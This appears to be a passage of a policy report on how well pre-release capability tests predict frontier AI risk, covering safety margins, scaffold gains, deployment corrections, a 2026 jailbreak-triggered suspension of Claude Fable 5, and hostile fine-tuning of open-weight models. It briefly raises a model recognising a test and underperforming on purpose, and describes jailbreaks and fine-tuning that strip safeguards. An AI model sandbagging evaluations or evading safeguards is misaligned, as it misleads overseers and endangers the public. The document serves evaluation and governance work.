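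The arithmetic depends heavily on "always" being true. If a single new scaffold raises the model's gain from 2 to 20 between two tests, the re-test only shows that the model has already become dangerous.

### Gains too erratic for any margin

If *G* is instead either 2 or 200, with equal chances, the model scoring 10 ends up at 20 or 2,000, and the model scoring 30 at 60 or 6,000. Both have a 50% risk of crossing the threshold. A fivefold margin would still allow the first and stop the second, but choosing between them at random would work just as well. To bring the risk to zero, the regulator would need a 200-fold margin, which only a model scoring 0.5 or less could meet. The regulator can still tell from the test that the model scoring 60 is certain to cross the threshold.

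How much a test can sort depends on two spreads, that of the scores and that of the later gains. Since gains multiply, it is easier to work with logarithms. If σ<sub>S</sub> is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the scores and σ<sub>G</sub> that of the gains, and the two are independent, the correlation between a model's score and its eventual ability is

ρ = σ<sub>S</sub> / √(σ<sub>S</sub>² + σ<sub>G</sub>²).

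For the three invented models, ρ is about 0.72 with the first set of gains and about 0.31 with the second. The formula does not include the average gain, so if every gain were ten times larger, the regulator would need ten times the margin, but the test would rank the models just as well.

The spread of the scores matters just as much. A test easily separates a school-level chatbot from a leading model, but it is much less useful for predicting which of three leading models with similar scores will cause trouble.

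Drug companies have long faced this problem because they choose among thousands of compounds using cheap early tests that only partly predict what happens in patients. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, modelled these choices mathematically. They measure a test by its predictive validity, the correlation between candidates' results on the test and their results on the outcome that matters. In their model, when good candidates are rare, raising that correlation by 0.1 often improved the choices more than screening ten times as many compounds. A stricter cut-off did little to make up for low validity.

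Adding more tests was also a poor substitute for using a better one. In one comparison, a single test whose correlation with the final outcome was 0.9 found one good candidate for every 14 screened. With three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, 70 had to be screened to find one. A second test could even make the choices worse if it agreed closely with the first but only weakly with the final outcome. Three hacking benchmarks run with the same poor scaffold may have this problem, since a capability the scaffold hides on one will probably stay hidden on the others.

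The figures do not apply to AI, because a drug company is looking for rare successes in a huge library, while a regulator sees perhaps a few dozen important models a year and has to decide about each. The principle should still apply, and it bears on the dispute between supporters and critics of margins. Gains from a larger token budget follow a fairly regular curve and look more like the first set of numbers, while gains from new scaffolds look more like the second. A margin can therefore work fairly well for token budgets and badly for scaffolds, even for the same model.

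### Why a bad result counts for more than a good one

Later work on a model mostly adds ability, so *G* is rarely below 1. If the score is already above the threshold, the model is dangerous regardless of later work. If the score is below the threshold, whether the model could become dangerous depends on *G*, which nobody has observed.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) centres on this asymmetry. A model that completes a task has shown that it can do it, but a model that fails may only have had a bad scaffold. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws known as buffer overflows. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

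A crude test that finds a dangerous ability is as good as a thorough one, so a regulator can act on such a finding even from a small outside team that had the model for only three days. If the same team finds nothing dangerous, that result deserves little weight. Barnett and Thiergart write that evaluations can indicate the latest point at which somebody has to act.

A bad result also leaves some doubt. It shows that the model can do the tasks in the test, but those tasks stand in for real attacks, which may be harder or easier. The success must also be genuine, and it was not when Sol extracted source code that gave away the answer.

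Barnett and Thiergart conclude from the asymmetry that a failed test is not strong evidence that an ability is absent. They are right that such a test cannot prove a ceiling, but a regulator can also use a probability. The model scoring 10, for example, had no proven ceiling and was still the best of the three to release. However, its 10% risk came from an assumed distribution of gains. Someone who thinks no such distribution can be estimated has good reason to reject the calculation, and there is little data on new scaffolds to answer them with.

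Statistics can make a good test result more informative about ordinary use. If testers draw 300 tasks at random from what users will ask and see no failure, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would complete 300 tasks without failing only about 5% of the time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a more flexible rule. Testers update an upper limit on the chance of meeting a new failure as results come in, and stop when it drops below a level they chose beforehand. The method limits the probability that they stop too early, even if they choose tasks based on earlier results or use a cheap, imperfect judge such as another language model.

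The guarantee applies to the mix of tasks users are expected to bring. It can allow for a known difference between that mix and the test, but nobody knows in advance what people will do with next year's scaffold. Attackers also look for a task that works and repeat it, rather than drawing tasks at random. The method is therefore better suited to accidents than to deliberate misuse.

The score itself is also partly a matter of luck. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model a set of tests arranged by severity, where the result is the most dangerous level at which some test catches the model. If *y* is the model's true level and *r* is the sensitivity of the tests at each level, the chance that the result comes out at *x* or lower is

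exp(−∫<sub>x</sub><sup>y</sup> *r*(*u*) d*u*).

If the tests are equally sensitive across the whole scale, say 0.05 per point, they understate the model's true level by more than 20 points 37% of the time. Doubling the sensitivity cuts that to 14%. A gap in the tests is worse, because if there are no tests between 60 and 95, a model whose true level is 95 can never score above 60, however often the testers repeat the existing tests.

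The shortfall is therefore likely to grow as models move into a range that nobody has written tests for. Bova and colleagues advise dividing the money between tests near models' current level and much harder ones, because the harder tests limit the delay before testers notice that a model has crossed the threshold. A regulator who looked only at current scores would tend to pay for the harder tests too late.

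### What the US Air Force learned from its wings

Aircraft engineers have used margins for more than sixty years to decide from ground tests how long a wing will last in the air. In late 1957 the US Air Force started using its B-47, a bomber designed for high altitudes, for steep bombing runs close to the ground, which strained the airframe far more. Several broke up in flight the following spring, according to AFGROW's *Historical Perspective on Structural Integrity in the USAF*, part of an engineering handbook. The designers had checked that the aircraft was strong enough, but not that it could withstand years of repeated strain.

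The Air Force then required fatigue tests. Engineers load an airframe repeatedly in a laboratory and divide the life it reaches by a "scatter factor", usually four, so a fighter meant to fly 4,000 hours has to last 16,000 in the test. Lincoln (2000), in *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements*, explains that the right factor depends on how much the lives of similar structures vary. About 3.5 may be enough for an aluminium structure of consistent quality, while high-strength steel may need 13. Spread matters in the same way in the formula for ρ.

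The F-111, a fighter-bomber whose wings swing back in flight, had steel wing fittings, and the Air Force calculated its safe life with the usual factor of four. A test structure survived 16,000 simulated hours under loads harsher than the Air Force expected in service, which it took to show a safe life of 6,000 hours. In December 1969 an F-111 lost a wing after about 100 flight hours, and both men on board died. Investigators found that a wing fitting had cracked when it was forged and that factory inspections had missed the crack.

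A scatter factor of 13 would not have prevented this, because it would still have cleared the aircraft for roughly 1,850 hours. Almost all the wings were sound and a few had a hidden flaw, much like the invented case where gains are either 2 or 200. To cover the flawed wing with a margin, the Air Force would have needed a factor of about 240, and no practical aircraft could have passed.

The Air Force instead tested every F-111 by cooling it to −40°C and loading it to its design limit. Cold makes this steel more brittle, so a smaller crack is enough to break it. An aircraft that survived could have no crack above a certain size, and because engineers knew how cracks grow, they could work out how many hours it could safely fly. They repeated the test after about 1,500 flight hours. Over the years 11 aircraft had major failures on the test stand, and Lincoln says that each would have failed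 in service sooner than the original fatigue tests had allowed. From 1972 the Air Force assumed in its standards that any part might contain a flaw, and required planned inspections to find it in time.

Unlike passing a capability test, passing the cold test puts a limit on the danger, because the test is harsher than anything the aircraft will meet in service and a reliable law predicts how cracks will grow afterwards. AI testers can partly create harsh conditions by removing safeguards, fine-tuning the model and allowing more compute than an attacker is likely to pay for. But they have no equivalent of the law of crack growth, so they can only guess how often to retest.

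Their job is easier in that every copy of a model starts out identical, so testing one covers all unmodified copies. But like the Air Force, they depend on hearing about changes in use. Lincoln mentions a failure in the T-38, a training jet, after the command that flew it drastically changed how it flew the jet without telling the maintenance engineers, who kept to their old inspection intervals.

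### Where the arithmetic is too simple

The invented example puts all dangerous abilities on one scale. Real models have a different score for each hazard, and many later gains are narrow, so a regulator would have to repeat the calculation for each hazard. The calculation also requires a scale on which multiplying makes sense, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. A success rate would not work, because 30% cannot grow twentyfold.

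Gains probably depend on scores, although the example treats them as independent, so it could understate or overstate how useful a test is. If stronger models gain more, as Davidson and colleagues observed, a test separates safe models from dangerous ones better than the example suggests. But distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, helps only if the other model is stronger. If distillation raised all three models in the example to 80, their original scores would no longer matter.

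Barnett and Thiergart raise two problems that no choice of numbers would fix. A margin works only if milder warning signs appear before the dangerous ability does. If the same improvement causes both, they could appear together, and the score would give no warning. A model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose. If only the most capable models could do this, some of the most dangerous models might score lowest, and a regulator who trusted the ranking would release them first.

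Finally, the regulator in the example decides only once, based on a laboratory test. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, an economics preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, find that two decisions are better. The regulator first either permits a full release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. After the trial, the regulator either lets everyone have the model or withdraws it. In their theory, this produces the best outcome for society even if developers are more optimistic than the public and keep their real opinion of the risks private, while a tax on expected harm does not. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a trial of this kind.

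Their model also shows why a small trial can be worthwhile. They set the chance that a trial produces useful information at (*m* / *k*)<sup>α</sup>, where *m* is the number of users, *k* is the number that would make useful information certain, and α is less than 1. If α is 0.5, a trial a tenth of the full size has about a 32% chance of producing useful information and exposes society to only a tenth of the harm. Such a trial could also reveal how much capability real customers manage to add, which a laboratory test cannot.

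The calculation works because Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm is proportional to the number of users. That assumption is reasonable for misinformation or for products that exploit people's weaknesses, but it fits biological weapons poorly. One user may be enough to cause the harm, and a trial that happened to exclude that person would look reassuring. The second decision also has value only if the regulator can still withdraw the model.

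## Who can raise capability after release, and whether a release can be reversed

Whether anyone can withdraw a model after release depends mainly on who holds its weights. The developer can still withdraw a hosted model, meaning a closed-weight one that runs only on servers the developer controls or has approved, but cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. Who holds the weights also affects who can make the model more capable, who would notice, and who could stop it.

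| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can fine-tune it | The developer, and customers if the developer sells fine-tuning | Anyone with data and some chips |
| Who can build a scaffold for it | Anyone with access | Anyone |
| Who can see how people use it | The developer, and any cloud company that resells it | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who sets the inference budget | Customers, up to the developer's limit | Whoever runs the copy |
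| Who can repair its safeguards | The developer, for all users at once | Each person who runs a copy, if they want to |
| Who can withdraw it | The developer, or a government that orders it to | Nobody |

Hosting a model does not prevent later gains from outsiders' scaffolds, but it gives somebody the chance to notice their requests and refuse them.

Hosted and open-weight models overlap in some ways. A company can run an open-weight model on its own servers and monitor its customers much as the developer of a hosted model would, but a customer who objects can download the same weights and run them elsewhere. If a thief copies a hosted model's weights, the developer loses control of that copy as completely as if it had published them.

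### What a developer can undo

Davidson and colleagues would allow a smaller safety margin for developers who monitor their customers, and add that these developers may also need to try fewer enhancements before release. Trying fewer enhancements looks riskier than reducing the margin, because monitors rely on test results to recognise a dangerous session.

How a developer might step in is the subject of a 2023 paper by three researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, describe five kinds of measure:

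- The developer can block particular users, or cut off everyone except a list of approved ones.
- It can limit how often people use the model.
- It can remove a feature, for example by filtering outputs, withdrawing fine-tuning or shortening the text the model can read at once.
- It can prohibit some uses, or stop the model from using certain tools.
- It can shut the model down, temporarily or for good.

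These measures match the main sources of later gains fairly well. Withdrawing fine-tuning access stops customers from changing the weights, limits on tools make a scaffold less useful, and usage limits cap the inference budget.

In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises the number of prompts that customers can send each hour. Agent software that used to stall a few minutes into every hour becomes practical, and start-ups rush to build on it. Journalists then discover that a group has used the agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company's security team restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It lifts the limit months later, after finding the culprits and adding controls. The company had caused the capability gain by raising the limit and could reverse it by lowering the limit, but it learned of the misuse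 from the press.

Where a developer monitors use, the margin has to last only until somebody can respond, which may be well before the next test. Suppose, purely for illustration, that outsiders' tools double a fixed model's ability every six months. If *t* is the number of months before anyone can respond, the margin *M* has to satisfy

*M* ≥ 2<sup>*t*/6</sup>.

A developer who needs a month to notice a gain and a week to respond needs a margin of about 1.2. If nobody is monitoring for gains and the next test is six months away, the margin has to be 2. Nobody can respond to a gain in an open-weight model, so *t* is as long as people keep using it. Three years of use would require a margin of 64.

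This calculation assumes steady gains. If a new scaffold raises the model's ability twentyfold overnight, a margin of 1.2 is useless, and the risk depends on how much harm an attacker can do in the five weeks before the developer responds.

A developer's ability to contain misuse also depends on whether the attacker needs to keep using the model. O'Brien and colleagues consider a user who has used a model to design a dangerous pathogen. Disabling the account contains the problem only if the user has not yet circulated the design. After that, the developer can still stop others from getting similar help, but it cannot recall the design. Monitoring is therefore a better substitute for a margin in hacking, where an agent calls the model at every step of an attack, than in biology, where one answer might be enough. The difference may be smaller for novices, who would probably have to ask for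 help many times.

Attackers are hard to notice even when their requests pass through the developer's servers. A patient attacker can spread the work over months so that no single event sets off an alarm. Security staff may have more data than they can read, and they learn to ignore alarms that are usually false.

Developers also have reasons not to withdraw a model. Withdrawal breaks the products that other companies have built on it, and customers may move to a less cautious competitor. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days, but few businesses depended on either by then. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to reserve in their contracts the right to restrict a model, arrange fallbacks for critical customers, and decide in advance what will trigger a response. In another of their cases, a model starts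 misbehaving at one in the morning, and the head of the security team shuts it down while the chief executive is asleep, because the company's plan allows it.

A regulator who accepts a smaller safety margin in return for monitoring should ask to see a plan for responding to what the monitoring finds, because monitoring does little good if nobody on duty at night has the authority to act.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

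In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a leading model three days after its release. The company had launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anyone who fully defeated Fable's safeguards would have had something close to Mythos.

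On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a private letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get permission before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

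The reason was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic thought this was far too little to justify a recall. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known, and says the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

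Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). The company was defending its own product, so this is not independent evidence, but it is a specific claim that the government, Amazon or any rival could check.

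The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small separate AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models.

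The episode is good evidence that a hosted release can be reversed quickly. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and it disabled access on the day the letter came. The episode is much weaker evidence that monitoring can replace a margin, because nobody had shown that the model had become more capable since its release. An outside company had instead found a weakness in the safeguards that earlier testers had not reported, even though Anthropic, the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch.

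This case also does not show that developers will withdraw models voluntarily, since Anthropic opposed the decision and would not have made it. The company says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process with clear rules. Export controls were poorly suited to the purpose, since an order about foreigners also took the model away from Americans. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the order raised legal questions about whether export controls can regulate access to AI models. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department a more direct route.

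If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension also did little to reduce what attackers could do, because they could have used a weaker model for the same job. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a scale that would rate the severity of a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. Officials can judge the first factor only if they have recent test results for other models.

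A developer that hosts its model can also build some of its margin into classifiers, rather than only into the test score. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers then reaches only harmless or borderline material. Anthropic can widen this margin after release, as it did in June, which is not possible with the margin in a release decision. However, the classifiers refuse some honest users' requests, and the margin only helps if attackers cannot get round the classifiers completely. Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but that somebody probably would eventually.

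To help it find such attacks, Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable, which it says has real costs with customers.

### Why the test before publication is the last control

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, it could not have switched the model off on the 12th. The new classifier would have protected only the people who chose to install it, and an attacker would not have installed it. O'Brien and colleagues say their measures are largely unenforceable for open models.

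Companies that rent out computing power could provide a partial check on harmful deployments. Most large deployments, including those of open models, run in these companies' data centres, and the companies already track each customer's chip-hours for billing. They could check the identity of a new customer who rents more than 1,000 chips for three months, help investigators trace an incident, and shut down a harmful deployment. This might work against a large operation, but someone who rents a few chips for a weekend looks like any other small customer, and someone who owns the chips does not appear in the records.

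Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has to estimate what others will do to the model afterwards. OpenAI tried this in August 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the published version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker can train the refusals away, so they fine-tuned the larger model to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

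They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They left out a third risk that OpenAI tracks, AI systems that improve themselves, because they thought the model was far from the danger level and fine-tuning would not bring it much closer.

Wallace and colleagues compared the result with a version of OpenAI's hosted o3 model that did not refuse requests, and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could, for example, meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

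The fine-tuned model did worse than o3 overall in both fields. In biology, it scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On four further tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Having several copies of the model vote on each answer did not help on the two biology tests where the researchers tried it. Further training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without harming the model's general abilities, much as Bowen and colleagues had found with Llama 3.

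OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, concluded that the model did not reach High in either field even after this fine-tuning (OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025)). The company also found that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

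OpenAI's study is a much better test for an open release than a count of refusals. OpenAI used its most effective training methods, which few attackers could match, so the testers had some of the head start that they usually lack with open models. But they could use only the methods of 2025. For instance, they found that scaffolds did little to improve the model's hacking, which may not hold for scaffolds built since. Because the weights are public, anyone could repeat the study with the tools of late 2026, and this would be one of the easiest ways to measure later gains. However, OpenAI could no longer respond to a bad result by withdrawing the model.

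Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the three rival open models or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, which errs on the side of caution for a decision about gpt-oss. But it could also lead readers to underrate the danger of open models already in circulation.

The comparison with existing models has another weakness if regulators rely on it alone. Suppose each new open model is 4% more capable than the best one before it, and regulators pass each one because it adds so little. After 18 releases, open models would be twice as capable. OpenAI avoided this problem by also checking whether the model reached a fixed level of danger, and a mandate for open models would need to do the same.

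### Expensive inference and the gap between open and hosted models

Ord gives a reason to worry less about open weights. If models' performance increasingly depends on long, expensive inference runs, a person who downloads or steals the weights still has to pay for the computing. If each copy uses a hundred times as much inference compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* concludes that this would "somewhat" reduce both the benefits and the risks of open-weight models.

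Ord makes an exception for people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding information about chemical or biological weapons. Extra inference is a small expense for them, and it makes more models good enough for those tasks.

Current prices suggest that the exception covers much of what regulators worry about. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest cyber range cost $168. Almost anyone could afford one attack at that price, while 10,000 would cost $1.68 million. If the cost rose a hundredfold, one attack would cost $16,800, which a criminal gang could still afford, and 10,000 would cost $168 million. Expensive inference would therefore limit mass attacks far more than attacks on a single hospital or power company. These prices are for a hosted model, and running one's own copy may cost more or less.

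Raising capability through inference might also weaken the check by cloud companies. Training a leading model takes many chips in one place, whereas inference can be split between many smaller providers. Ord expects this to make identity checks and data-centre monitoring less effective, because any single provider may not see much of the work.

The importance of open weights also depends on how far open models trail the best hosted ones. If open models reach the same level a few months later, withdrawing a hosted model withholds its capabilities for only those few months. During that gap, tests of the best hosted model give defenders early warning of what anyone will be able to download once open models catch up.

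OpenAI's study provides one rough measurement. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and about four months later the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b roughly matched it on SecureBio's biology tests, though not on most of OpenAI's own. One pair of models from the same company cannot establish a general figure. The comparison also favours the open model, which got extra biology training that the version of o3 without refusals did not.

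Kimi K2.7, a successor to one of the open models in OpenAI's study, could do what the jailbroken Fable did. Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code, so the task was probably easy, and the Fable episode is weak evidence that the gap had closed by June 2026. Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak unlocked none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and a fair measure of the gap would have to test those abilities.

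### The same test with different pass marks

Hosted and open-weight releases both require measuring what the model can do with its safeguards off, but the acceptable score differs. OpenAI treated its hosted ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology and released it with safeguards, while it published gpt-oss only after concluding that the model stayed below High even in the hands of hostile users. If the same limit had applied to both, OpenAI would either have had to withhold ChatGPT Agent or have been free to publish weights with the same abilities.

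A mandate should give open models no credit for safeguards, and testers should fine-tune them for harmful tasks, as OpenAI did. For a hosted model, testers can take into account the safeguards and the developer's limits on use, and can accept a smaller margin if the developer shows that it can detect and respond to misuse. A later re-test can lead to new restrictions on a hosted model, but for an open model it can only be used to warn defenders.

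This holds developers of open models to a stricter standard for the same abilities, and they will object. One way to reduce the burden is to let them host a model first and publish the weights later, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023. The hosted period would not show what hostile fine-tuning can add, so the developer should have to test again before publishing the weights. The draft Great American AI Act already counts publishing the weights as a substantial modification.

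However, a law should not automatically give every hosted model the smaller margin. A developer that keeps no logs, has nobody on duty at night, or guards its weights badly cannot reliably reverse a release, and should have to meet something closer to the standard for open models. The same applies to any hazard where a single answer could cause the harm, because withdrawing the model afterwards would not undo that harm.
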